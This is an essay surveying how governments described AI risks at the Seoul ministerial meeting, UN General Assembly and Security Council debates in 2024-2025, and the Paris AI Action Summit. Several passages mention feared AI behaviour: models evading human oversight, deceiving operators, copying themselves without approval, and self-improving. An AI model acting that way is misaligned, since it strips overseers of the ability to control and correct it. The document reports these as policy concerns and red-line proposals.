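The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described two risks. They wrote that some frontier models might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" is important because people can already learn some chemistry in a library, so testers have to find out how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could learn without it.

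The ministers' other severe risk was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. Testers have to look for both capability and propensity, because a model may be able to deceive its operators but never try, or may try and fail. Unlike the vague wording on control at Bletchley, the ministers' wording describes behavior that a laboratory can test for.

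They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* led with this plan. Sixteen AI companies, from regions including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, made a related promise to consult governments when deciding which risks they would consider unmanageable, according to another UK government release.

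Like the Bletchley signatories, the ministers did not mention military AI. They also left out disinformation, which the Bletchley signatories had singled out. When they discussed work, they focused mainly on retraining people to use AI.

MLex (2024) reported that China sent representatives to the ministers' session but did not join the agreement. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories, while Mexico and New Zealand are new to it. China may have objected to the sharper language on control, but it may have objected just as much to the leading role the ministers gave to AI safety institutes, which at that point existed mainly in Britain, the United States and countries allied or friendly to them.

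### Two existential threats

On 22 September 2024, two days before the General Debate opened, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future. In the Global Digital Compact, annexed to the Pact, they committed to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to Just Security.

Guterres then told the Assembly that two existential threats were compounding the world's uncertainty: the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, "in particular, Artificial Intelligence". He had paired them at Davos that January, according to the World Economic Forum (2024), and did so again there a year later.

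Researchers who call AI an existential risk usually mean that it could kill everyone or take control from people for good. Guterres seems to have used the word to convey how large he thought the problem was. In the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2024), he asked whether AI would lead to more freedom or more conflict, to a more sustainable world or a more unequal one, and to people who were better informed or easier to manipulate. He complained that a handful of companies, and even individuals, had enormous power over AI with little accountability. His worst case was a "Great Fracture", in which the world splits into two internets, two markets and two economies, and every country has to pick a side. VOV World's *UN warns of existential threats of AI and climate change* reports similar concerns from the later Davos speech: disrupted economies, lost trust in institutions and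 deeper inequality. He did not describe machines escaping human control in the General Assembly address, and a coder who took "existential" as a warning about loss of control would be mistaken.

In his last speech to the UN General Assembly, Biden spoke of AI's "profound risks" and gave a short list of disinformation and misuse risks, from deepfakes to novel pathogens and bioweapons (Biden, 2024, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*). He also asked whether AI would narrow digital divides, and whether it would give dictators "more powerful shackles" for the human spirit, a fear DeLaurentis had raised in the Council in 2023. Biden thought there might be no greater test of leadership in the years ahead than how governments dealt with AI, but he spent only a few paragraphs on it, near the end of a speech about Ukraine, Gaza and his own decision to leave office.

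Boric, the president of Chile, asked the Assembly to remember a law of robotics from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, that a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Just Security calls this the first law, but it is the "Zeroth Law", which Asimov added later and placed above the others. It protects humanity, while the first law protects individual human beings. According to the summary of his speech on the United Nations' *Chile* page, Boric talked about AI that reproduces the prejudices in its databases and about large companies that cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. He said that unless governments demanded traceable algorithms, data audits and human correction, the world might see the "digital extermination of non-hegemonic cultures". His concern was for people whose languages and customs barely appear in the data, rather than about rebellious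 machines. Scholz had made the same point more mildly the year before.

Just Security reports the speeches by Guterres, Biden and Boric under a heading about existential threats. The heading fits Guterres's language, but neither Biden nor Boric described an existential threat.

### What most delegations talked about

Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024) reports that development was again the most prominent digital issue on the first day of the debate, and that speakers increasingly tied it to equal access to AI. Türkiye wanted equal access to breakthroughs such as AI. The Maldives talked about using AI in health and education, and Vietnam about technology transfer. Cybersecurity, usually a common topic, came up in only two speeches that day. On the last day, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 6 of UNGA79* (2024), Burundi asked for universal, affordable internet access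 that would include AI, and Kiribati and Djibouti asked for training and technology. Because these reports cover every digital subject, they are better evidence of the general trend than of how many governments emphasized AI.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was the first head of state to speak. In *Speech by President Lula*, Lula da Silva (2024) described an "oligopoly of knowledge" in AI, with control passing to a small number of people and companies in an even smaller number of countries. He wanted AI that reflected the Global South and intergovernmental governance in which every state had a seat, which cheaper computers for Brazil would not provide. Colombia warned of a global oligarchy and said that public power had to control AI. Malawi's president, Lazarus Chakwera, said the current arrangement gave some nations "unfair advantages over others".

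A few European speakers also worried about power. Surasky's *AI in Key Actors' Statements during the General Debate* reports that Charles Michel, who represented the European Union, called data and AI instruments of "economic and political subjugation". He urged countries to resist pressure to choose a side in a confrontation between blocs, a concern close to Guterres's fear of a Great Fracture. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised a people-centered approach, "AI for good" and help with building capacity. As in 2023, China's General Debate speech named no particular danger.

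Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, raised disinformation and said AI could become a weapon of control. He also noted that climate change has annual conferences but AI has no comparable framework. That gap may help explain the Secretary-General's choice of words. Governments already accept the UN as the place to negotiate about the climate, so a Secretary-General who puts AI beside climate change is also arguing for the UN's role in governing AI. Presidents have less need to make that case, and their voters want jobs, hospitals and connections.

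### Weapons

Ireland and Sri Lanka spoke on the last day. Ireland called for prompt action to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons and supported Guterres's proposal for a treaty by the end of 2026. Sri Lanka, which had named no harm from AI in 2022, said AI posed a challenge to international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies may fight.

The two statements are only loosely related. Ireland wanted a new treaty by a set date. Sri Lanka was concerned about whether existing law can still work, since it relies on a person to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A government could share that concern and still prefer to apply the existing rules better rather than negotiate a new treaty. Syria condemned the use of modern technologies as instruments of death, and Türkiye cited the "cyberterror" attacks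 in Lebanon, but as Digital Watch reports them, neither remark was about AI.

### The Security Council in December 2024

The United States held the Council's presidency in December and organized a meeting on AI, which Security Council Report called one of its "signature events". Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting on the 19th. An expert had told the Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, but Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of two experts invited to this meeting, said there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. He also said that predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation "have clearly been overblown". He expected machines to surpass human intelligence, probably within a decade or two, and to remain under human control because guardrails would shape their behavior as laws shape people's, but he did not explain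 how engineers would build such guardrails.

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council spoke at its *9821st meeting* (2024), and the verbatim record allows a count by risk. The table includes brief mentions.

| Risk | Members that raised it | One specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access and concentrated power | Algeria, Britain, China, Ecuador, France, Guyana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Russia, Sierra Leone, United States | Algeria: the AI divide is about "sovereignty itself" |
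| Military escalation | Algeria, Britain, China, Ecuador, Guyana, Japan, Mozambique, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, United States | United States: a malfunction in weapons software could start a conflict by accident |
| Disinformation | Algeria, France, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, South Korea, Switzerland, United States | Sierra Leone: campaigns could destabilize fragile African societies |
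| Misuse | Algeria, China, Ecuador, France, Guyana, Mozambique, Slovenia, South Korea, United States | South Korea: North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programs |
| Loss of control | South Korea; Russia in passing | South Korea: AI "out of human control" |
| Labor disruption | None | |

Even in a body that deals with war, more members mentioned unequal access than any other risk. Several only mentioned it. Britain's James Kariuki, for instance, talked about narrowing digital divides while listing his country's aid for African research. Algeria, Guyana, Sierra Leone, China and Russia made it a central subject. Guyana and Sierra Leone wanted the global fund for AI that the Secretary-General's advisory body had proposed.

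Only South Korea's ambassador, Joonkook Hwang, presented **loss of control** as a reason to act. He said future dangers could come "not only from humans abusing AI" but also from AI that people no longer controlled. He called such AI a potentially boundless threat, with unlimited knowledge and influence, and concluded that cooperation without borders was the best hope. He had just quoted a passage from Henry Kissinger's last book about how AI might upset the entire international system. South Korea had hosted the ministers who wrote about models evading oversight, so his warning continued its earlier diplomacy.

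Other governments now said little on the subject. Mozambique had given the clearest warning in 2023, when it invoked the sorcerer's apprentice, but this time its foreign minister spoke about disinformation, cybercrime, terrorism and decisions that machines make in war. Ecuador had explained the alignment problem in 2023 and now did not mention it. The United Kingdom had convened the Bletchley summit, but its representative, Kariuki, said only that AI's risks "could escalate conflicts and cause harm" before turning to its uses in peacekeeping. Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, did not repeat the image of a runaway horse. He wanted AI "under control" and military systems under human control, but he also warned against letting fear paralyze progress. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, remarked that everybody could agree not to let AI "dominate human beings and human values", then moved on. The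 meeting's title was as broad as in 2023, so its scope does not explain the change. However, the speakers were often different people, and one speech from each government is thin evidence that it has stopped worrying.

Slovenia gave the most concrete account of **AI in war**. Its representative cited reports that AI was helping to identify targets in densely populated residential areas of Gaza, with many civilian casualties. Guyana spoke of weapons programmed to choose targets without further authorization and of reports that drones had monitored and sometimes attacked civilians in the Middle East. Fu wanted the major powers to respect one another's security concerns, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

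Members disagreed about what to do. Algeria, Ecuador and Mozambique asked for binding rules on military AI or autonomous weapons. France and Japan backed the expert talks in Geneva. Malta, which had wanted a ban in 2023, now hoped those talks would produce "adequate regulation". Sierra Leone asked for clear international standards with human oversight. Switzerland insisted that existing law applied in full. South Korea, Britain and the United States promoted voluntary principles for armed forces, and Blinken recalled that Biden and Xi Jinping had just affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nebenzia thought it was too early even to discuss rules of responsible behavior for AI-enabled weapons, since the experts in Geneva had not agreed on basic terms.

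Three members also talked about surveillance, which is outside the six categories. Blinken said repressive regimes were using AI to target journalists and dissidents. Malta and Sierra Leone wanted safeguards against the same practice, without accusing anyone of it.

The American and Russian speakers disagreed over who would write the rules. Blinken listed company pledges, a G7 code of conduct and a treaty on AI and human rights, and said the Council should help to set, update "and eventually enforce" international norms. Nebenzia replied that the United States wrote rules for others and then exempted itself, as he said it had done with trade and the climate. On AI, he cited Washington's blacklisting of four more Russian technology firms eight days earlier, although an American-sponsored resolution on AI promised a non-discriminatory business environment. One of the firms was a facial-recognition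 company whose developers had once beaten Google's in a competition. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* carries his warning in its subheading. The sanctions were a response to Russia's conduct, chiefly its war in Ukraine, which Nebenzia left out. But many poorer countries that have no part in that war also fear exclusion, and he told them that widening technological inequality was itself one of the main threats to peace.

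The French representative, Jay Dharmadhikari, said the next summit, in Paris, would work toward a common framework for governing AI and look at AI's environmental impact and at market concentration. He did not mention the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organizers divided the work into five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. They put safety under trust. Since December, Donald Trump had returned to office on 20 January and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety the same day, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that rivaled leading American ones.

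Vice-President JD Vance told the leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, criticized European rules on data and online content, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. He also argued that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule protects the public or the company. This is a fair objection to costly licences, which small competitors may be unable to afford. It is a weaker objection to testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, because those tests would fall mainly on the few companies whose models are strong enough to need them.

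Vance did warn that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance and to spread propaganda, and that countries buying their technology would chain themselves to an "authoritarian master". He plainly meant China. He was reassuring about jobs, saying that AI would never replace human beings.

Emmanuel Macron, the host, wanted investment as much as Vance did. He publicized about 109 billion euros of planned spending on AI in France and adapted Trump's oil-drilling slogan to "plug, baby, plug", a reference to the country's plentiful nuclear electricity. He promised simpler rules but defended the need for them, arguing that people would not adopt technology they did not trust. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also promoted investment, announcing a plan to mobilize 200 billion euros and insisting that the AI race was far from over. She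 defended the European Union's AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, but conceded that Brussels had to cut red tape.

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, covered the widest range of concerns. He called job losses AI's most feared disruption, but said that technology changes the nature of work without ending it, provided that governments retrain people. He wanted computing power, talent and data for the Global South. To illustrate bias, he said that an app asked to draw a person writing with the left hand would probably draw the right, because right-handed pictures dominate its training data. He also mentioned the worry that machines might become more intelligent than people, but set it aside by asserting, without argument, that humans alone hold the key to their future. China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, attended as Xi's special representative. He offered to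 cooperate on development and security and spoke of sharing AI's achievements, much as Wang had done in New York.

The final Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet had about sixty signatories, including China, India, Brazil, Japan, Canada, South Africa, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Their first priority was to make AI accessible to reduce digital divides. They planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, training and working conditions, supported a platform for public-interest AI, and warned against market concentration. They also said that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. They did not mention biological weapons or models that evade oversight,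 and they set no thresholds.

The United States did not sign the summit declaration and published no formal reasons. Press reports attributed this to its dislike of the wording on multilateral cooperation, which fits the tone of Vance's speech. Britain did not sign either. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. The government denied that it was following the United States. Some critics doubted this, but a few days later the government acted on its stated concern by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turning it toward crime and national security.

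People who feared catastrophe from AI saw the Paris summit as a retreat. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity. The governments' statements support this view. Nine months earlier they had described how a model might deceive its operators, but in Paris they replaced this with a sentence praising the earlier meetings.

Others saw the Paris summit as a correction to Britain's. Britain had gathered 28 countries to discuss a subject that mattered most to those with frontier companies. A summit about the dangers of other countries' models has little to offer a country where most people are still offline. Paris took up access, work and market concentration, which speakers from Brazil to Burundi had been raising at the UN, and attracted about twice as many signatories.

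The second reading explains the new subjects and the longer list of signatories, but not the omissions. The Seoul ministers' statement had sections on both safety and inclusivity, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had signed it. Poorer countries had therefore not demanded silence on severe risks in return for attention to their own concerns. The change is easier to trace to the richer governments, which had come to Paris to compete for investment. The weaker text still did not win over the United States and Britain, which had led the earlier work on safety. The United States, whose vice-president wanted fewer rules, did not sign, and Britain said it declined because the signatories had avoided the hard questions.

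## September 2025 to summer 2026: the US rejects global governance and the UN dialogue begins

Seven months after the Paris summit, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the Security Council's third formal meeting on AI. So many governments from outside the Council joined the open debate that South Korea had to suspend it overnight twice. All fifteen Council members spoke on the first day, 24 September 2025, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

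### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The sentence continues "in global governance of AI" in the transcript and in the United Nations' press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, but "and global governance of AI" in Klare (2025), *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. If he said "and", he objected to global governance altogether, not only to a central authority. The rest of his speech fits this broader version better, since he said the way forward lay in the "independence and sovereignty of nations" and not in "bureaucratic management".

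Nine months earlier, Blinken had told the same Council that it should help set and eventually enforce international norms for AI. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, noted the change in tone.

Kratsios did warn that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence", destabilize relations between states and strengthen "systems of political control and social engineering". The warning about deterrence counts as military escalation, but political control falls outside the six categories, as does the surveillance that Blinken had complained of. Kratsios offered American law as the answer to both of his warnings, promising that AI for national security would meet the highest US standards on privacy, civil liberties and transparency. He dismissed "social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" as false dangers and said that fixating on them held back progress.

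He argued against international rules on the grounds that overregulation encourages centralization and so makes tyranny more likely. A rule that binds everyone needs somebody strong enough to enforce it, and whoever holds that power can abuse it. This is a reasonable worry about a world regulator, but a much weaker objection to the yearly meeting and scientific panel that the General Assembly had created a month before, which had no power to prescribe anything.

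Kratsios offered American products instead of common rules. He said an export program would supply complete packages of AI technology that allies and trading partners could use to build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems". Several African speakers had just complained that relying on foreign technology threatened their sovereignty.

### Britain, China, Russia and France

David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, made the strongest claims about the technology itself. He said that diplomats, peacebuilders and terrorists all now carried superhuman expertise in their smartphones, and that superintelligence was "on the horizon, able to operate, coordinate and act on our behalf". The risks he named were new chemical and biological weapons within reach of "malign actors", disinformation, and armed conflict that begins through miscalculation. Two years earlier, Dowden had followed his remarks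 on superintelligence with a warning about loss of control. Lammy gave no such warning, and his phrase "on our behalf" implies that superintelligence would do what people want.

Lammy proposed "resilience", meaning learning to use AI and embedding it safely in society. He pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute and to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Klare counts him among the speakers who wanted formal measures on military AI, but Lammy asked only for "new safeguards and guardrails", without saying what form they should take. He also raised a concern outside the six categories, that AI could increase world electricity consumption by as much as Japan uses.

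China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spent much of his speech on unequal access. He objected to countries that cut supply chains, stretch the idea of national security and put up "high fences around a small yard", a phrase American officials had used for their own export controls. He also wanted to prevent an arms race and lethal autonomous weapons, and asked the Council to consider misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. He said AI must remain under human control, but in the same sentence as his remark on autonomous weapons, so this is weak evidence that he feared AI escaping human control.

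Ma supported a central role for the UN and called the Council's role "indispensable". He said China would run 200 training programs on AI and the digital economy for developing countries and had proposed a global AI cooperation organization. Ma was therefore offering training and a seat in a new body to the same countries that Kratsios was courting with American technology.

Russia's representative named more risks than most speakers but did not want the Council to address them. The risks included fake content that sways elections, interference with other countries' critical infrastructure, and an AI race that could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". The representative argued that rivals racing to outdo each other would advance an "unknown and uncontrolled technology" without enough work on safety. Dowden made a similar argument in 2023.

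Russia was also one of the few governments to talk about jobs at the Council. No member had mentioned them there in December 2024. The representative cited a projection by the International Monetary Fund that AI could take over nearly 40% of jobs worldwide. According to the transcript, the representative said AI would replace some of this labor and supplement the rest, but the UN's press summary omits this qualification. The representative expected rich countries to gain the most, and the resulting inequality to cause social tension and new conflicts.

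Russia objected to action by the Council, arguing that AI in general lies outside its mandate. It also argued that Western states hold too many of the fifteen seats and could impose rules that preserve their lead. Russia preferred forums in which every state takes part, such as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and a new UN mechanism on cybersecurity. Its representative also criticized the idea of "responsible" military AI because a small group of countries would decide which uses are good and which are bad. The concern about who writes the rules is fair. But the representative admitted that participants in the Geneva talks had not yet agreed on basic terms, so Russia's preference for that forum is also consistent with wanting no rules at all.

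France again emphasized disinformation, which its representative said threatened democracies and endangered peacekeepers. He fully agreed with Guterres that no machine should decide on life and death without human control. But Guterres wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, while France wanted the expert talks in Geneva to continue beyond that year.

### Weapons already in use

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that in the fighting between India and Pakistan four months earlier, in May 2025, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time attacked another with autonomous loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until they find a target. He concluded that AI makes war politically easier to start, leaves less time for diplomacy, and mixes cyberattacks, physical attacks and propaganda in unpredictable ways. He wanted a ban on AI uses without meaningful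 human control, and communication between states about AI and nuclear weapons to reduce the risk of miscalculation. But he did not say which decisions the munitions had made on their own, so the example shows less about AI than he suggested.

India answered the next day, in the session covered by the second transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. India's Sibi George accepted that military AI raises ethical, legal and security problems and supported efforts to regulate it. He also said that "a country in our neighborhood" had sponsored terrorism for decades under the protection of nuclear weapons, and that responsible conduct applies to all of a state's policies. Both governments favored rules for military AI, but each also used the subject to criticize the other.

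Vivian Balakrishnan of Singapore repeated his 2023 observation that human fingers are often no longer on the trigger. This time he also argued that nuclear deterrence works because each side assumes that it faces another human being, with inhibitions and an instinctive regard for life. If states hand strategic decisions to AI, that assumption fails, and mutually assured destruction may no longer restrain anyone. The argument applies even to an AI system that follows its instructions perfectly, because it could still lack the fear on which deterrence relies.

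Other speakers also worried about AI and nuclear weapons. Australia's Penny Wong said that human judgment and conscience had so far constrained nuclear war, and that AI has neither. Indonesia's foreign minister called AI in nuclear command systems a real threat and "not science fiction". Costa Rica proposed adding the issue to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, repeated Zelenskyy's warning to the General Assembly the day before that the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history" because this one included AI. Zelenskyy considered rules for AI in weapons as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Sybiha said such rules would be harder to enforce than nuclear controls because nuclear weapons are difficult to acquire and move, whereas AI "has no physical borders" and Russia could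 share its battlefield experience with North Korea or Iran. Ukraine was meanwhile expanding its use of AI in air defense and had begun testing it for clearing mines.

Lithuania, which also feels threatened by Russia, called AI a "cornerstone of modern deterrence strategies". Its representative praised Sky Fortress, a Ukrainian system that uses AI and acoustic sensors to identify incoming threats and choose a cheap way to stop each one. Armenia, which lost a war in 2020 to an opponent with better drones, took almost the opposite position. Its deputy foreign minister said states should discuss the military benefits of AI only once they had regulation and a common understanding. Facing a stronger army does not by itself predict a government's position on military AI.

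The Maldives accused Israel of using algorithms to "commit genocide at machine speed" in Gaza. It then made one of the debate's more practical proposals, "battlefield black boxes" to help determine whether armies had complied with the laws of war.

### What African and Latin American governments asked for

Speakers from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean raised nearly every risk. The table lists the main concerns and requests of twelve who spoke in the first two days.

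| Speaker | Risks it stressed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Unequal access; an arms race; armed groups with new weapons | Rules on military AI; human decisions on lethal force |
| Burundi | Autonomous weapons; manipulated information; surveillance | International standards; an expert body on AI and peace |
| Costa Rica | Accidental escalation; nuclear risk | A treaty on autonomous weapons as soon as possible |
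| Ecuador | Autonomous weapons; organized crime; a race for frontier AI | A binding framework for military AI |
| Guatemala | Escalation; loss of control; weapons of mass destruction | Red lines for AI development |
| Guyana | Evasion of sanctions; cheap autonomous weapons for armed groups | Use of AI to monitor sanctions and ceasefires |
| Kenya | Dependence on foreign technology; cyberattacks; deepfakes | Shared standards; regional expertise |
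| Mexico | Biased targeting; shorter decision times in nuclear command | Legal reviews before AI enters any weapon |
| Morocco | AI in the hands of terrorists; disinformation | A Council measure modeled on Resolution 1540 |
| Panama | Disinformation; extremist recruitment | A regulatory framework; independent audits |
| Sierra Leone | Concentrated power; generative AI in weapons | A ban on its use against civilians; a global survey of military AI |
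| Somalia | Technological dependency; disinformation in peace processes | Global standards; regular monitoring by the Council |

The African speakers raised concerns about power as well as access. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa had 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that internet coverage was 38%, compared with over 68% worldwide. He also said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for military technology. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the data of the communities most affected. Kenya's minister, William Kabogo, said developing countries supply raw data and talent to richer countries, then buy back the systems those countries build and come to depend on them. More investment could improve Africa's data capacity and internet coverage, but it would not settle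 the complaints about power.

Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said the subject was "quite visceral" for Africans because advances in shipbuilding had carried them into slavery and gunpowder had killed them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He expected the next great invention to hurt them too, unless a global framework limited the few countries and companies that control it. His survey made sense because, as he pointed out, there is little empirical data on how armies use AI.

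The Democratic Republic of the Congo raised a risk that no category covers. Its minister said the war on its territory was partly about seizing minerals used in AI hardware, and she asked for a system to trace them. If she is right, demand for these minerals makes AI a contributor to armed conflict even before anyone uses it as a weapon.

Morocco's proposal was the most legally ambitious. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI would bind all members without a treaty. But the United States could veto it, and it would face the difficulty Sybiha described, because a model is much easier to copy than a warhead.

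Mexico's deputy foreign minister was sceptical of the voluntary principles that South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States had promoted. He said it is not enough to speak of responsible use while nobody is sure that the technology behaves predictably.

### Losing control, in four versions

Lee compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people or become a beloved companion, an image he took from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He also said that if AI escaped human control, the world would face a "dystopian future" of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. Most of these are things people do with AI, rather than things AI would do on its own. In December 2024, his ambassador had distinguished more clearly between human abuse of AI and AI beyond human control.

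Belarus's foreign minister, Maksim Ryzhenkov, quoted President Lukashenko's warning that self-teaching AI "could doom humankind if it spirals out of control". Most of his speech was about the West, which he accused of drawing a "silicon curtain" to keep the rest of the world from developing AI. Lee had used the same image that week, but blamed a failure to prepare rather than a deliberate policy. Chow (2025), in *The UN's AI warnings grow louder*, found the Belarusian speech one of the most interesting of the debate for what it said about inequality.

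President Nataša Pirc Musar of Slovenia had nearly the opposite fear. She said AI was "neither artificial nor intelligent" because it recycles human knowledge and "hallucinates all the time", meaning it makes things up. An error-prone system is dangerous in a weapon because it is not clever enough. She still agreed with Guterres that AI was both an existential threat and a great opportunity.

Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, was the most specific. He suggested that the Council consider red lines, meaning limits that AI developers must not cross, and gave three examples: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves; autonomous replication, in which they copy themselves without permission; and help with making weapons of mass destruction. The ministers in Seoul had named self-copying and help with chemical or biological weapons in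 2024, but as risks for which to set thresholds rather than as red lines.

Three days earlier, Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, had publicized the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists had signed it. Digital Watch's *Weekly #231 UNGA80 turns spotlight on digital issues and AI governance* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted an international agreement with robust enforcement by 2026. Guatemala asked the Council only to "consider" red lines, and it gave no deadline.

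### The 2025 General Debate

The General Debate had opened on 23 September, the day before the Council met. DiploFoundation's software extracted 1,281 arguments from the speeches, of which 297 concerned AI and other digital issues. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) lists them by country. The software combines similar arguments, so Greece, Barbados, Mauritius and Zimbabwe share one sentence on the new UN bodies. The list is therefore a good guide to which topics governments raised, but not to how strongly they expressed their views.

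President Trump announced an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001. Trump presented AI as a remedy, so his proposal does not belong under misuse, although it concerns the same weapons that worried Lammy. The proposal is in some tension with Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance the next day. The United States could lead the effort without a central UN authority, but other governments would have to trust the system's findings, which would require giving them some say in what data it uses and who runs it.

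Barbados complained that a well-known commercial AI platform had tried to deny access to historical details such as the Barbados slave code, the seventeenth-century law that treated enslaved people as property. The complaint fits better under concentrated power than disinformation, because the platform withheld true information and a foreign company had decided what Barbadians could learn about their own past. This is one government's experience with one unnamed product, and the cause may have been a clumsy filter against offensive material, though that would not have changed the effect on Barbados.

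Many governments talked about access to AI. Nigeria said AI must stand for "Africa included". Grenada contrasted children who walk miles for water with children who use AI in their lessons. Bangladesh argued on security grounds that an unfair distribution of AI's benefits could leave a whole generation excluded and open to "harmful temptations". Türkiye did not want AI to become a new tool of domination and suggested that the UN's Technology Bank for the poorest countries could help close the gap.

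Some governments presented their own plans. Guyana was setting up a very large data center, Sri Lanka proposed a neutral "sovereign" AI zone, and Uzbekistan wanted a mechanism for sharing AI models in healthcare, education and culture. Among richer countries, Italy described an AI hub that would involve hundreds of African startups, and Britain described its partnerships with African nations. These plans expand access to AI without much changing who holds power.

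Governments that wanted rules disagreed about how strict they should be. Bahrain called for an international convention on AI, and Côte d'Ivoire for binding universal standards. Saudi Arabia asked only for international laws on military AI and autonomous weapons. Latvia wanted quick regulation that would not halt progress. Malawi saw rules as a way to gain access to AI, arguing that AI would deepen inequality without a global framework.

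Greece gave one of the broadest warnings, covering disinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few multinational companies, but its most urgent concern was children's mental health. It argued that the platforms were running an unsupervised experiment on children's brains and should face health and safety rules like any other industry. Mozambique, whose deputy foreign minister had warned the Council about loss of control in 2023, now talked about labor, exclusion, manipulation and autonomous weapons. Bolivia feared that capitalism would misuse AI and speed up climate change.

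None of the arguments that Digital Watch lists under AI describes AI escaping its developers' control. North Macedonia mentioned "incalculable risks for civilisation" and Liechtenstein a technology that was developing largely unchecked, but both remarks are too vague to count as more than mentions. Governments therefore hardly raised loss of control in the Assembly, though a handful raised it in the Council the same week, just after Bengio told them that scientists did not know how to prevent it.

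### What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue may do

The two new UN bodies began as recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory group that Guterres had set up. Governments agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact that September. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025.

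The **Scientific Panel** has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites nominations and recommends candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. It later did so by a recorded vote. Each year the Panel summarizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report for the Global Dialogue, and it may send the Assembly up to two updates. Its reports must be "policy-relevant" but "non-prescriptive", so the Panel can find a kind of AI system dangerous but may not tell governments to ban it.

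Governments can discuss the Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs' summary is not binding. *The artificial intelligence we want*, an article from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes the Panel as an early warning system against threats that include AI in autonomous weapons. But the Dialogue, to which the Panel reports, would have no mandate to discuss such a warning because military AI is excluded.

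These limits help to explain why governments as different as China, Russia, France and Pakistan all welcomed the two bodies at the Council, since a government gives up nothing by attending a meeting that cannot bind it. Kratsios did not mention either body by name.

The Assembly launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, the day after his speech. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said AI was "unstoppable" but could not be "ungovernable". He was one of the few leaders that week to emphasize labor, warning that many jobs would disappear and leave millions unprotected. He also pledged three million euros. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, compared the task of governing AI to the one the UN's founders faced with the atom. Bhutan, China and the United Arab Emirates talked about economic growth.

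Chow doubted that any of this would affect AI development, since UN advice does not bind companies in Silicon Valley. The governments present could bind them through national laws, but the US, which has the most authority over those companies, had just refused to take direction from the UN.
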